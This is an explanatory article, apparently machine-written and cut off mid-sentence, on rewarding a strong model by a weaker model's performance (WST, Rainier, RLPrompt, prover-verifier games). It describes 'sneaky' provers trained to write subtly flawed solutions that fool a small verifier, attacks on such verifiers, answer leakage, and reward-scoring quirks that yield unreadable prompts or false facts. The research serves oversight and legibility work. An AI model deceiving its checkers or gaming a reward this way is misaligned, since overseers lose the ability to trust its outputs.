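# Rewarding a strong model for how much it improves a weaker model's performance

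## How a weak model's improvement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model has produced. A scoring procedure gives the text a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that text with a high reward becomes more probable. In mathematics and programming, the procedure usually checks whether the model's own answer is correct. Between 2022 and 2026, several research groups built systems in which one model writes an explanation, a hint, a proof or a practice problem for a second model to read. The writer's reward depends on how well the second model then performs or how highly it scores the text.

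Papers call the writer a teacher, tutor, prover or introspector, and the reader a student or verifier. Here, the helper is the writer, which is the model being trained, and the weak model is the reader, whose behaviour yields the reward. The weak model is often frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the helper's change.

### Why anyone would train a model this way

One motive is to produce good teaching material for other models. Developers often train models on worked solutions written by a model trained with reinforcement learning, a practice called distillation. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, point out that a reward for correct answers trains a model to solve problems from scratch, whereas distillation needs solutions that another model can learn from, so developers filter and rewrite the solutions afterwards. Cetin and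 colleagues instead reward an explanation according to how probable it makes the known solution for a student model. For a related purpose, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SHERPA*, train a tutor on simulated students with the eventual aim of teaching people.

The other motive is oversight. People will have to follow or check the work of systems more capable than they are, and a small model can stand in for the person during training. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) rewards solutions that a small verifier finds convincing, and gives three reasons for using a model in place of a person. Models already help to judge other models' output, and they scale better than human judges. Researchers can vary the gap in training compute between writer and checker and measure the effect. And where human feedback on advanced systems is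 limited, text that a less capable model can check may also be somewhat easier for a person to check. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) has the same purpose. During training, it passes a strong model's unfinished solution to a weaker model at random moments, and gives a reward only if the weaker model can continue it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) states that written reasoning helps oversight only if weaker monitors can find the gaps and errors in it.

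These motives call for different tests of success. A system that produces teaching material succeeds if other models learn from the text, while one meant for oversight succeeds only if people understand or check the text better. A small model's score is indirect evidence that people do.

### One training step

*WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) describes one of the simplest versions, Weak-to-Strong Transfer. Its helper is smaller than its reader, the reverse of the usual arrangement. For mathematics, a helper with 1.5 billion weights writes instructions for a reader with 7 billion. The loop is otherwise standard.

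1. The trainer draws a problem from a dataset and asks the helper for instructions that would help another model to solve it.
2. The helper writes a text.
3. The reader receives the problem together with the text and writes ten separate answers.
4. A program marks each answer right or wrong, takes the share that are right, and subtracts the share that the same reader gets right without any instructions.
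5. The optimiser uses the resulting number to update the helper's weights. The reader's weights do not change.

In symbols, the reward for a text is

r = (1/K) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) − s

where K is the number of answers, g₁ to g_K are their marks, and s is the reader's unaided score on that problem, averaged over ten attempts. The same formula covers tasks with no right answer. For a dataset of conversations, Ge and colleagues let two scoring models grade one reply for helpfulness and harmlessness and used the average of the grades as the mark.

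The paper reports improvements of 98 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 45 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The small helpers brought no such improvement before training. Instructions from a larger and far more capable OpenAI model, which had not been trained as a helper, made the reader slightly worse on GSM8K. Ge and colleagues conclude that writing useful instructions is a different task from solving the problem. The whole approach rests on this distinction, because if solving and helping were the same skill, an ordinary reward for correct answers would train both.

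### From a number to a change in the weights

The loop needs reinforcement learning because calculus cannot pass through the middle of it. The helper picks its words by random sampling, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a sampled word has no derivative with respect to the weights. The standard way round is a formula from the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. Write π(z | x) for the probability that the helper produces text z for problem x, and R(z) for the reward. Then

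gradient of the average reward = average of R(z) × gradient of log π(z | x)

where both averages run over texts that the helper samples. The formula follows from one line of calculus, since the gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π. As Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe, the update looks like ordinary supervised training in which the model supplies its own examples and the rewards act as their weights. The optimiser never needs to know why a text earned its reward.

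Raw rewards make this estimate noisy, so trainers compare each text with others. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of outputs for the same problem and replaces each reward by

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a helper writes four texts for one problem, and the weak model's solve rates after reading them are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61. The update makes the last text more probable and the other three less probable.

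If every text in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which peaks when half the outputs succeed. When each output has a 5 percent chance of success, all eight outputs in a group get the same reward about two-thirds of the time. A helper therefore learns little from problems that the weak model either fails or solves regardless of which text it reads.

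Dividing by the standard deviation also has drawbacks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that it weights questions unequally according to their difficulty, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable. The problem is worse when the reward comes from a weak model's sampled answers. Eight equally good texts will still have slightly different solve rates by chance, and the division scales those differences up to the same size as real ones.

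GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, typically the helper as it was at the start. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outcomes of P × log(P / Q)

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P puts more probability on outcomes that Q makes unlikely. If P is a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping them gives 0.51, so the order matters. The penalty discourages the helper from writing strange text that happens to score well instead of normal prose, but Xu and colleagues trained their tutor without one.

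### Three signals from one reader

A weak model can yield a reward in three ways. In the formulas below, x is the problem, z is the helper's text, and a is the known correct answer.

A likelihood reward is the logarithm of the probability that the weak model W assigns to the correct answer after reading the text:

likelihood reward = log W(a | x, z)

The trainer feeds the weak model the problem, the text and the correct answer, and gets the probability of each token of the answer in a single pass, so the weak model does not have to write anything. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and adding their logarithms gives its log-likelihood. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36 and log-likelihood −1.02.

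Logarithms matter most for long answers. A proof of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, which is too small to be useful as a reward. Its log-likelihood is −10.5, which rises noticeably if a better explanation makes some of the steps more predictable. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared both kinds of reward on models that score their own reasoning, without a second model. On short mathematical answers, the two performed about equally well. On long answers, the plain probability produced no learning, and only the logarithmic rewards worked in every setting.

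A solve-rate reward lets the weak model try the problem K times and counts the successes:

solve-rate reward = (number of correct answers) / K

Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the plain probability of the reference answer equals the expected success rate from sampling. This holds when the model answers immediately and only one wording counts as correct. If the weak model reasons before it answers, a likelihood measured right after the helper's text leaves out the effect of that reasoning, while a solve rate includes it.

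A solve rate measured from K sampled answers has a standard error equal to the square root of p(1 − p)/K, where p is the true chance of success. The students that Xu and colleagues used solved 36 percent of their problems unaided. With p = 0.36 and ten samples, the standard error is about 0.15, so a text with no effect could easily produce a measured rate of 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.04 would take 144 answers per text. Even with ten answers per text, a group of eight texts requires eighty attempts per problem, while a likelihood reward needs eight passes.

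A verifier score applies when the helper's text is itself a complete solution. The weak model reads it and estimates whether it is correct:

verifier score = v(x, z), a number between 0 and 1

A weak model used as a verifier never produces an answer of its own, so there is no unaided performance to compare with. The verifier's score can also disagree with the other signals. A hint that stops short of a solution may raise the solve rate but give a verifier almost nothing to approve. A fluent solution with a hidden error may get a high score, which is why Kirchner and colleagues combine the score with a check of the strong model's answer.

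### The same help, ranked differently

Likelihood and solve rate are based on the same probability, but they can rank two texts differently by how much each helped. This can happen when one text was written for a problem that is hard for the weak model and the other for a problem of medium difficulty.

| | Chance of a correct answer without the text | Chance with the text | Gain in log-likelihood | Gain in solve rate |
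|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.04 |
| Text B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Text A multiplied the chance of success by five, while Text B did not quite double it, so the logarithm, which measures ratios, ranks Text A higher. The solve rate ranks Text B higher because its absolute gain was ten times as large. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. A weak model with Text A still fails 95% of the time, which is little use to someone who needs the problem solved now. But a reward that reflects the rise from 0.01 to 0.05 gives the helper something to learn from on problems where success is still rare.

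Sampling makes the solve-rate and likelihood rewards differ more. If the weak model samples ten answers, all ten will be wrong about 60 percent of the time after it reads Text A, compared with 90 percent without it. A solve rate based on ten answers therefore often misses the improvement, while a likelihood reward always detects it.

On a single problem the disagreement is milder, because a higher probability always has a higher logarithm, so only the spacing changes. If the four solve rates in the earlier example were exact probabilities, their logarithms would give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, which is a larger penalty for the worst text and a smaller reward for the best. Over a whole run, using the logarithm favours consistent helpers. A helper whose texts always bring the weak model to 0.50 has the same average solve rate as one whose texts bring it to 0.05 half the time and 0.95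 the other half, but the first has an average log-likelihood of −0.69 and the second −1.52.

The training algorithm also changes the scale. Davis and Recht show that with right-or-wrong rewards, plain REINFORCE maximises the probability of success, while GRPO comes close to maximising the arcsine of its square root. On twice that arcsine, the scale that matches GRPO's gradient, Text A gains 0.25 and Text B 0.93, so the medium problem still counts for more, but by a factor of nearly four instead of ten. All such rescalings have the same optimum when there is only one question, but with many questions they determine how much effort goes to each, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one rescaling to another. When exact probabilities serve as rewards, GRPO can remove the difference between the two problems, because a group split evenly between 0.01 and 0.05 gets the same advantages,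 −1 and +1, as a group split evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. The choice between likelihood and solve rate then mainly affects noise, spacing within a group, and how the signal combines with any other reward.

### Gain and level

Weak-to-Strong Transfer rewards the strong model for the weak model's gain, which is the weak model's score after reading the strong model's output minus its unaided score. Other systems reward the score after reading. The two rewards produce the same training when the weak model is frozen, although the gain seems to measure help more accurately because it gives no credit for problems the weak model could already solve.

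The unaided score b on a given problem does not depend on what the helper writes. Subtracting b from every reward changes the REINFORCE gradient by b times the average of the gradient of log π(z | x). That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the texts' probabilities, which is always 1. The expected update therefore stays the same, as Xu and colleagues, who define their objective as a gain, note in a footnote.

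Within a GRPO group, the weak model's unaided score cancels exactly, with no averaging needed. If the weak model scores 0.36 unaided, the four texts with solve rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 have gains of −0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.44. The mean is lower by 0.36 and the standard deviation is unchanged, so the advantages are the same as before. Errors in measuring the unaided score also cancel if the whole group shares one measurement. If each text had its own measurement, the errors would differ and add noise.

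Ge and colleagues describe their reward as positive if and only if the instructions improve the reader's performance. That is true of the reward, but GRPO's update does not always make a text with a positive reward more probable. Two of the four texts above improved performance by 0.04 each, and GRPO still makes them less probable because the group included a better one. If every text in a group lowered performance, GRPO would reinforce the least harmful.

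The subtraction is still useful for reporting how much the helper contributed and for comparing problems of different difficulty. It can affect training once the weak model is also learning, because the unaided score then changes, possibly in response to what the helper wrote. It also matters if the reward is not a plain difference, for example if it is a bonus given only when the gain passes a threshold.

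### Copying out the answer

Neither gain nor level distinguishes helping the weak model from giving it the answer. If the helper writes "the answer is 42" and 42 is correct, a weak model that scored 0.36 unaided will now answer correctly almost every time, and the likelihood of the correct answer will be close to its maximum. Even an excellent explanation can't earn a much higher reward. This problem, called leakage, is the basic weakness of both the likelihood reward and the solve-rate reward. Cetin and colleagues identify the extreme case, an explanation that merely repeats the solution, and Xu and colleagues describe a tutor that works the whole problem so that the student only has to reproduce it.

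The helper's incentive to give away the answer depends on how likely it is to have the correct one. In Weak-to-Strong Transfer, the helper is a worse solver than its reader, so an answer it gives away will often be wrong and lower the reward. Cetin and colleagues put the correct solution in the helper's prompt, so the helper can simply copy it. Leaked answers are visible in the helper's text. Training can also favor wording that raises the score through some peculiarity of one weak model, and detecting that requires a held-out reader, a model or person that played no part in computing the reward.

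## Facts and prompts scored by a frozen model (Rainier and RLPrompt)

Rainier and RLPrompt, two systems from 2022, each trained a language model to write text for a second, frozen model. Rainier's trained model writes a fact in ordinary English to place before a question. RLPrompt's writes a prompt of a few tokens, usually gibberish, to place beside a text that the frozen model has to classify or rewrite. Both trained models made the frozen model more accurate, though neither was stronger than the model it helped.

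### Rainier: a fact before the question

In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) tried to improve a model's answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions. Datasets of such questions rarely include a useful fact for each one, so the training signal had to come from the reader's answers. The helper began as T5-large, a general language model with 0.77 billion weights, and the reader was UnifiedQA-large, a question-answering model of the same size.

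The helper first learned to imitate statements that GPT-3-Curie, a model with 13 billion weights, had written about the training questions. It then went through reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group average that GRPO uses.

The reader chooses an answer by scoring every option. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the option, averaged over its tokens so that long options can compete with short ones. The margin m is the score of the correct option minus the highest score among the wrong ones, so the reader is right whenever m is positive. Liu and colleagues compute the margin with the fact and without it:

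reward = ½ × [tanh(m with the fact) − tanh(m without the fact)]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It changes quickly near zero and flattens out on both sides. A fact that turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one gets a reward of nearly 1, and a fact that does the reverse gets nearly −1.

One riddle in the data is about what causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers, and the options are tuna, iron, trash, garlic and pubs. UnifiedQA got it wrong alone but right when given Rainier's fact, "Garlic is a strong-smelling food." Suppose that without the fact, UnifiedQA scored garlic at −1.6 and tuna, the best wrong option, at −1.2, and that with it, garlic rose to −0.7 and tuna fell to −1.5. The margin goes from −0.4 to 0.8, its tanh goes from −0.38 to 0.66, and the reward is ½ × (0.66 + 0.38) = 0.52. The reward would be only 0.016 for a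 fact that widened the margin from 2 to 3 on a question UnifiedQA already had right, or for one that moved it from −3 to −2 on a question it still got wrong. Training therefore concentrates on questions where the margin is close to zero.

A likelihood reward increases when the correct option becomes more probable, even if the wrong options gain as much, whereas the margin increases only when the correct option gains relative to the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues trained helpers with several rewards and measured the reader's average accuracy, in percent, on development questions.

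| Helper's training | Five datasets used in training | Four new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 55.1 | 39.6 |
| Imitation only | 57.0 | 40.7 |
| Gain in the correct option's score | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Probability of the correct option | 59.1 | 40.6 |
| Gain in that probability | 60.7 | 40.9 |
| Margin reduced to right or wrong | 58.3 | 41.2 |
| Margin with tanh (Rainier) | 60.4 | 41.5 |

The gain in the correct option's score, a likelihood reward, came last among the rewards and did worse than imitation alone on new datasets. But the whole spread is less than 2.5 points. With a frozen reader, the probability and the gain in probability should push training in the same direction, yet they ended 1.6 points apart on the training datasets, so noise and scaling could account for much of the other differences too.

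On test questions, Rainier's facts raised the reader's average from 55.2 to 59.6 percent on the five datasets. The largest improvement, from 45.7 to 54.1, came on QASC, a set of science questions. Three other datasets used in training showed no improvement, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because UnifiedQA had already trained on them. On the four new datasets, the average rose from 41.9 to 43.8. For comparison, GPT-3-Curie, a model sixteen times Rainier's size, was prompted with a few examples to produce facts. Rainier's facts helped the reader more on the datasets Rainier had trained on, but Curie's helped more on the new ones, bringing the reader to 45.0 percent on the development questions, compared with 41.5 for Rainier's.

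These figures partly reflect selection among answers. At test time the helper writes ten facts, the reader answers once with each fact and once with none, and only the most confident of the eleven answers counts.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the helper had merely learned the quirks of one reader by giving the helper's facts to four readers not used in training: three UnifiedQA models of other sizes and a different model called Unicorn. All four improved, including one with four times as many weights as the helper. This is good evidence that the helper did not just learn a trick that works on one model, although three of the four belong to the same family as the original reader.

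Three NLP experts also judged facts from eight of the datasets, without knowing how each fact had affected the reader. They rated 64 percent of the facts true and 25 percent false, and could not settle the rest. They found 58 percent helpful for reasoning about the question and 24 percent harmful. Their judgments mostly matched each fact's effect on the reader. Of 420 facts that had corrected a wrong answer, they called 84 percent helpful, and of 246 that had turned a right answer wrong, they called 62 percent harmful.

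A quarter of the facts are false because the reward doesn't depend on whether they are true. For a riddle about a man found dead in a shop, the helper wrote "The doctor is the one who killed the man", which states an answer as if it were a fact. Rainier's helper has to guess when it leaks an answer this way, because its input lists the options without marking the correct one.

### RLPrompt: a prompt for a whole task

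*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a helper to find one short prompt for a whole classification task. To classify a film review, the reader receives the review, the prompt and a blank, and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. The main reader was RoBERTa-large, a model trained to fill in blanks. The helper was distilGPT-2, which has only 82 million weights. *RLPrompt* froze it too, and trained only a small added network of 3.1 million weights. After training, the user keeps the prompt and discards the network.

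The reward depends on the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of its strongest rival:

reward = 200 × gap if the gap is positive, and 180 × gap if it is negative

The trainer averages this over 16 labelled examples per class. Deng and colleagues worried that a reward based on plain probability would favour prompts that push the reader toward one label whatever the input, so they gave correct classifications extra weight. This penalises such prompts only slightly. Suppose two labels share all the probability. A prompt that yields "great" for every review with 95 percent confidence has a gap of 0.9 on half the examples and −0.9 on the other half, for an average reward of 9. A prompt that gets every review right with 55 percent confidence receives 20, but one that gives both labels equal probability receives 0, so the useless "great" prompt still ranks above it.

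Rewards also vary because some inputs are easier than others. Deng and colleagues therefore sampled several prompts for each input and rescaled the prompts' rewards with the formula that GRPO used two years later. Without this step, training in the review-rewriting experiments often collapsed until they retuned the scale of the reward.

Across seven sentiment and news datasets, the reader averaged 75.8 percent accuracy with five-token prompts, compared with 68.6 with hand-written prompts and 69.5 when its own weights were retrained on the same few examples. On four other datasets, most with many more classes, retraining reached 84.1 percent, compared with 68.0 for the five-token prompts.

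In the rewriting experiments, the frozen model had to turn a negative review into a positive one or the reverse. The reward was the sum of a score for preserving content and a score for style. With GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion weights), the learned prompts averaged 61.4 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency. Three hand-written prompts averaged 53.4, though the best of them scored 62.3.

One of the learned prompts for this task contains the words "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". For news classification, the string "imentariesariesaryary" gave about 80 percent accuracy. Sentiment prompts often contained recognisable words such as "Absolutely" and "downright". With "Absolutely" alone as the prompt, RoBERTa-large reached 91.7 percent accuracy on film reviews, compared with 82.8 percent for the hand-written prompt.

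The prompts also carried over to other models. On film reviews, two-token prompts trained on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2 percent on that model and 89.9 on RoBERTa-large, close to the 90.7 of RoBERTa-large's own prompts. Prompts trained on GPT-2-medium, a different type of model, scored 90.5 on RoBERTa-large. Deng and colleagues report sharp drops when prompts move from large models to small ones, but part of the drop comes from the small models being worse classifiers. RoBERTa-large's prompts scored 68.8 on distilGPT-2, but distilGPT-2's own prompts scored only 72.2. Some transfers failed. Prompts trained on the smallest RoBERTa scored 59.3 percent on GPT-2-small, compared with 80.5 for that model's own prompts and about 50 for guessing.

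RLPrompt's advantage over ordinary prompting did not hold in a later test. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025), whose first author also worked on RLPrompt, tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over six classification tasks, RLPrompt averaged 67.5 percent, while a prompt containing one plain worked example averaged 69.6. For rewriting reviews, RLPrompt scored 4.1 and plain examples scored 54.4 when the model wrote a single output. When the best of 32 outputs was kept, as in the original experiments, RLPrompt scored 54.4 and plain examples scored 69.6.

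### Why one helper wrote sentences

Rainier's helper learned to imitate GPT-3 before reinforcement learning began, so it could already write factual statements. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the frozen model scored 53.7 percent on the training datasets with the helper's text, which was worse than with no text. RLPrompt's helper started with an untrained layer between a small language model and its output, and its only input for classification tasks was the word "classification".

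Rainier also discouraged its helper from departing from ordinary language by subtracting a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2, measured against the helper as it was after imitation. If a fact had become 1,000 times more probable since then, its reward fell by 0.2 × ln 1000, or about 1.4. For scale, rewards initially had a standard deviation of 1. RLPrompt's standard form had no such penalty.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain in general terms why such a charge matters. Many strings make a given answer probable, and most of them are unreadable. A search that maximises only log P(answer | prompt) has no reason to prefer the readable ones. They propose maximising

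log P(answer | prompt) + log P(prompt)

where the second term measures how natural the prompt is as language. A KL penalty brings in the same term. If β is the weight of the penalty and π₀ the starting helper, the best distribution over texts z for a problem x is

π*(z | x) ∝ π₀(z | x) × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". With a likelihood reward and β = 1, the last factor is simply the probability of the answer given the text, and the logarithm of the whole expression is the sum that Nando Tezoh and colleagues propose. Rainier's reward is a margin, but π₀ enters in the same way, so a string that the starting helper would almost never write needs an enormous reward to become common.

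Their experiments suggest that the fluency term may not be enough unless the search also starts from fluent text. They searched for questions that would lead a small Llama model to a given answer. When the search started from random tokens, it produced unreadable prompts even with the fluency term. A sampling method that started from a fluent question produced the most natural text of any method they compared, and the answers were only slightly less probable after its questions than after the real ones.

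Length also mattered. Rainier's facts could run to 32 tokens, enough for a sentence, while RLPrompt's prompts were limited to two or five. Deng and colleagues tried to make five-token prompts fluent by allowing only the 20 continuations that GPT-2 rated most probable at each step. This produced prompts such as "I love my life (", and the score for rewriting reviews fell from 61.4 to about 47. Readability lowered performance much less when a prompt had room for a sentence. The hand-written prompt that scored 62.3 was a plain instruction of about fifteen words.

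Rainier's facts also have to favour a different option for each question, which no fixed string can do. RLPrompt's classification prompt is the same for every input and only has to get the frozen model to perform the task, so a meaningless trigger can be enough. The two systems differ in all of these respects at once, and no experiment has separated their effects.

### Text that works on models and means nothing to people

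Unreadable prompts can also improve newer models' accuracy. Wang and colleagues started from prompts containing one worked example and deleted tokens wherever that improved accuracy. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this removed about half the text and raised average accuracy from 69.6 to 77.5 percent. With an older OpenAI model, they cut a well-known instruction for arithmetic problems down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and accuracy rose from 81.5 to 86.7 percent.

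Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined what such strings contain. They searched for unreadable prompts that reproduce the effect of a natural one, then removed one token at a time. A single token, often a punctuation mark, usually accounted for most of the effect. This fits with *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), which found that many tokens were filler. Natural prompts also depend on a few tokens, but the unreadable ones use more words that are rare in the training data. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds apart.

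Evidence on transfer between models is mixed. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that unreadable substitutes for natural prompts carry over from one model to another. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, scrambled short passages into text that people could hardly read but two 7-billion-parameter models could still reconstruct. They then asked other models questions about the passages. GPT-4o answered 88 percent correctly with the scrambled text, 98 percent with the original, and 61 percent with the words only shuffled and mixed with stray symbols. On passages from arithmetic problems, its accuracy fell from 95 percent with the original text to 53 percent with the scrambled text.

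Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found much weaker transfer in *Spurious Prompts*. They searched for prompts unrelated to the task by forbidding all task-related vocabulary. With prompts found for OLMo-3-7B, that model scored 89.7 percent on grade-school arithmetic, while a small Qwen model scored 37.8 percent. The Qwen model scored 53.2 percent with prompts found for it. The content of the prompts probably explains why they transferred less well than Duan and colleagues' strings. Those strings still contain names and numbers from the original passage, which any capable model can pick out, and their search used two models. Batorski and colleagues' prompts contain nothing about the task, so they can only exploit how one model reacts.

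Success with held-out models is therefore weak evidence that people can understand a text, since GPT-4o can use a passage that a person cannot follow. Only human readers can show whether people can understand it, as the specialists did for Rainier's facts.

Fluency is not a sufficient test either. Batorski and colleagues' main prompts are grammatical English about personas, rituals or tone, which is irrelevant to the tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B they averaged 73.2 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0 for prompts that an automatic optimiser had tailored to each task. On a set of graduate-level science questions, gibberish did about as well as the irrelevant English (55.2 and 54.4 percent). Part of the effect may come from the format of the answers. With prompts found using medical multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model scored 0.1 percent on arithmetic, so low that it was probably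 answering in the wrong format. A KL penalty would discourage the gibberish but might barely affect the irrelevant English.

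## Solutions rewarded for convincing a small verifier (prover-verifier games)

Rainier and RLPrompt kept the weak model frozen, so a quirk that raised the reward early in training still raised it at the end. Kirchner and colleagues instead retrain the weak model several times. The stronger model writes complete solutions to maths problems, and the weak model, called the verifier, scores them and is retrained on solutions that include the ones that misled it. "Prover" is a better name than "helper" for the stronger model here, because half the time it is trained to mislead the verifier and is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

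### The game and its order of play

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", whatever the correct answer is. Both gain from clear evidence when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier.

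In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, or of the most plus-like patch if there was none, and the verifier learned to check that spot. Anil and colleagues also trained verifiers alongside fully cooperative provers, which never argued for a wrong answer. Other provers could easily deceive those verifiers.

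The order of play also matters. Anil and colleagues proved that the game has the right equilibria if the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the question. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, including signs that the answer is no, so the prover does best to send uninformative messages. A verifier that already knows the question can settle on the right answer to it and ignore the prover. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring all messages and the prover having no reason to improve them.

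### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game from yes-or-no questions to the word problems of GSM8K, and added 100,000 similar problems generated by ChatGPT. Every problem has a known numerical answer, so a program can mark a solution right or wrong. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had a little extra training on human-written mathematics. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

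A round has four steps.

1. Provers from earlier rounds, including the untrained starting model, write solutions to the verifier's problems. The trainer balances the collection so that half the solutions are correct.
2. A fresh copy of the small model learns from these solutions to give correct ones higher scores than wrong ones.
3. A fresh copy of the large model becomes the new prover. For each problem, its prompt assigns it at random to be helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The optimiser is PPO, with a small KL penalty.
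4. Training stops when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. The new solutions join the collection for the next round.

Only the collection of solutions changes from round to round, since both models start again from their original weights.

The verifier learns by comparison. For a correct solution z₁ and a wrong solution z₂ to the same problem x, training raises

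log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂))

where V is the verifier's score, which can be any number, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the expression is log 0.5, or −0.69. If the correct solution is ahead by 2, it is −0.13. A small penalty on large scores keeps V centred on zero.

The sneaky prover is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Its prompt presents this as a study aid for the user and includes a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows one problem over several rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover reached 36 by writing that five times nine is 36. In round 3,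 its arithmetic was correct but it misread the problem, giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75.

Kirchner and colleagues found the same trend across many problems when they had GPT-4 grade short portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion stayed bad in every round, but the average portion improved, so the errors became confined to a smaller part of each solution.

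### Completeness, soundness and the equilibrium theorem

Kirchner and colleagues call solutions checkable when two conditions hold. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same family could write. Write c(x, z) = 1 if solution z to problem x is correct and 0 if it is not, h for the helpful prover, and v for a verifier score between 0 and 1. Then

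completeness: for every x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every prover s and every x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0

Soundness is easier to achieve if it only has to hold for provers of one family. This restriction also matches the practical need to trust solutions from a model of known size and training.

In the theorem, the verifier chooses first and the prover responds with whatever earns it the most reward. They are in equilibrium when neither can do better by changing. Kirchner and colleagues prove that these equilibria correspond exactly to complete and sound checking. The proof is by contradiction. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by writing that solution, and the verifier would be making an avoidable error. If the helpful prover were wrong on some problem, it could earn more by switching to a correct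 solution.

This requires a reward that is always higher for solutions that suit the prover's role than for those that do not, and that increases with the verifier's score among solutions that suit the role.

The theorem also assumes that the prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, that it always finds its best response, and that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models sample at random, cannot compute every mapping, and are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Their proof also implicitly assumes that the verifier can reach zero error. Anil and colleagues state a similar assumption, that some available verifier can already perform a complete and sound check. A theorem that assumes a capable verifier cannot establish whether a particular small model is good enough, which is the practical question.

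Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that if the verifier in the original yes-or-no game can randomise its answers and make occasional mistakes, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be a valid proof system, or vice versa. In their counterexample, one input whose correct answer is yes is so common that the verifier minimises its average loss by answering "yes" most of the time, so it also accepts false claims about rarer inputs. OpenAI's verifier also minimises an average loss, and no small verifier is perfect, so the same danger applies in practice.

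Kirchner and colleagues therefore tested soundness by training provers only in the sneaky role to attack the verifiers. The usual prover shares its weights between the two roles, which might make it worse at the sneaky one. Over five rounds, attackers needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. All these attacks used reinforcement learning from the same starting model, so the results show how much training one kind of attack needs but don't cover other kinds.

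### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of combining the verifier's score with the program's mark. In the formulas, V is the verifier's score and V′ is V minus the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem and role. A solution suits the role if it is correct and the role is helpful, or if it is wrong and the role is sneaky.

The signed relative convincingness reward is

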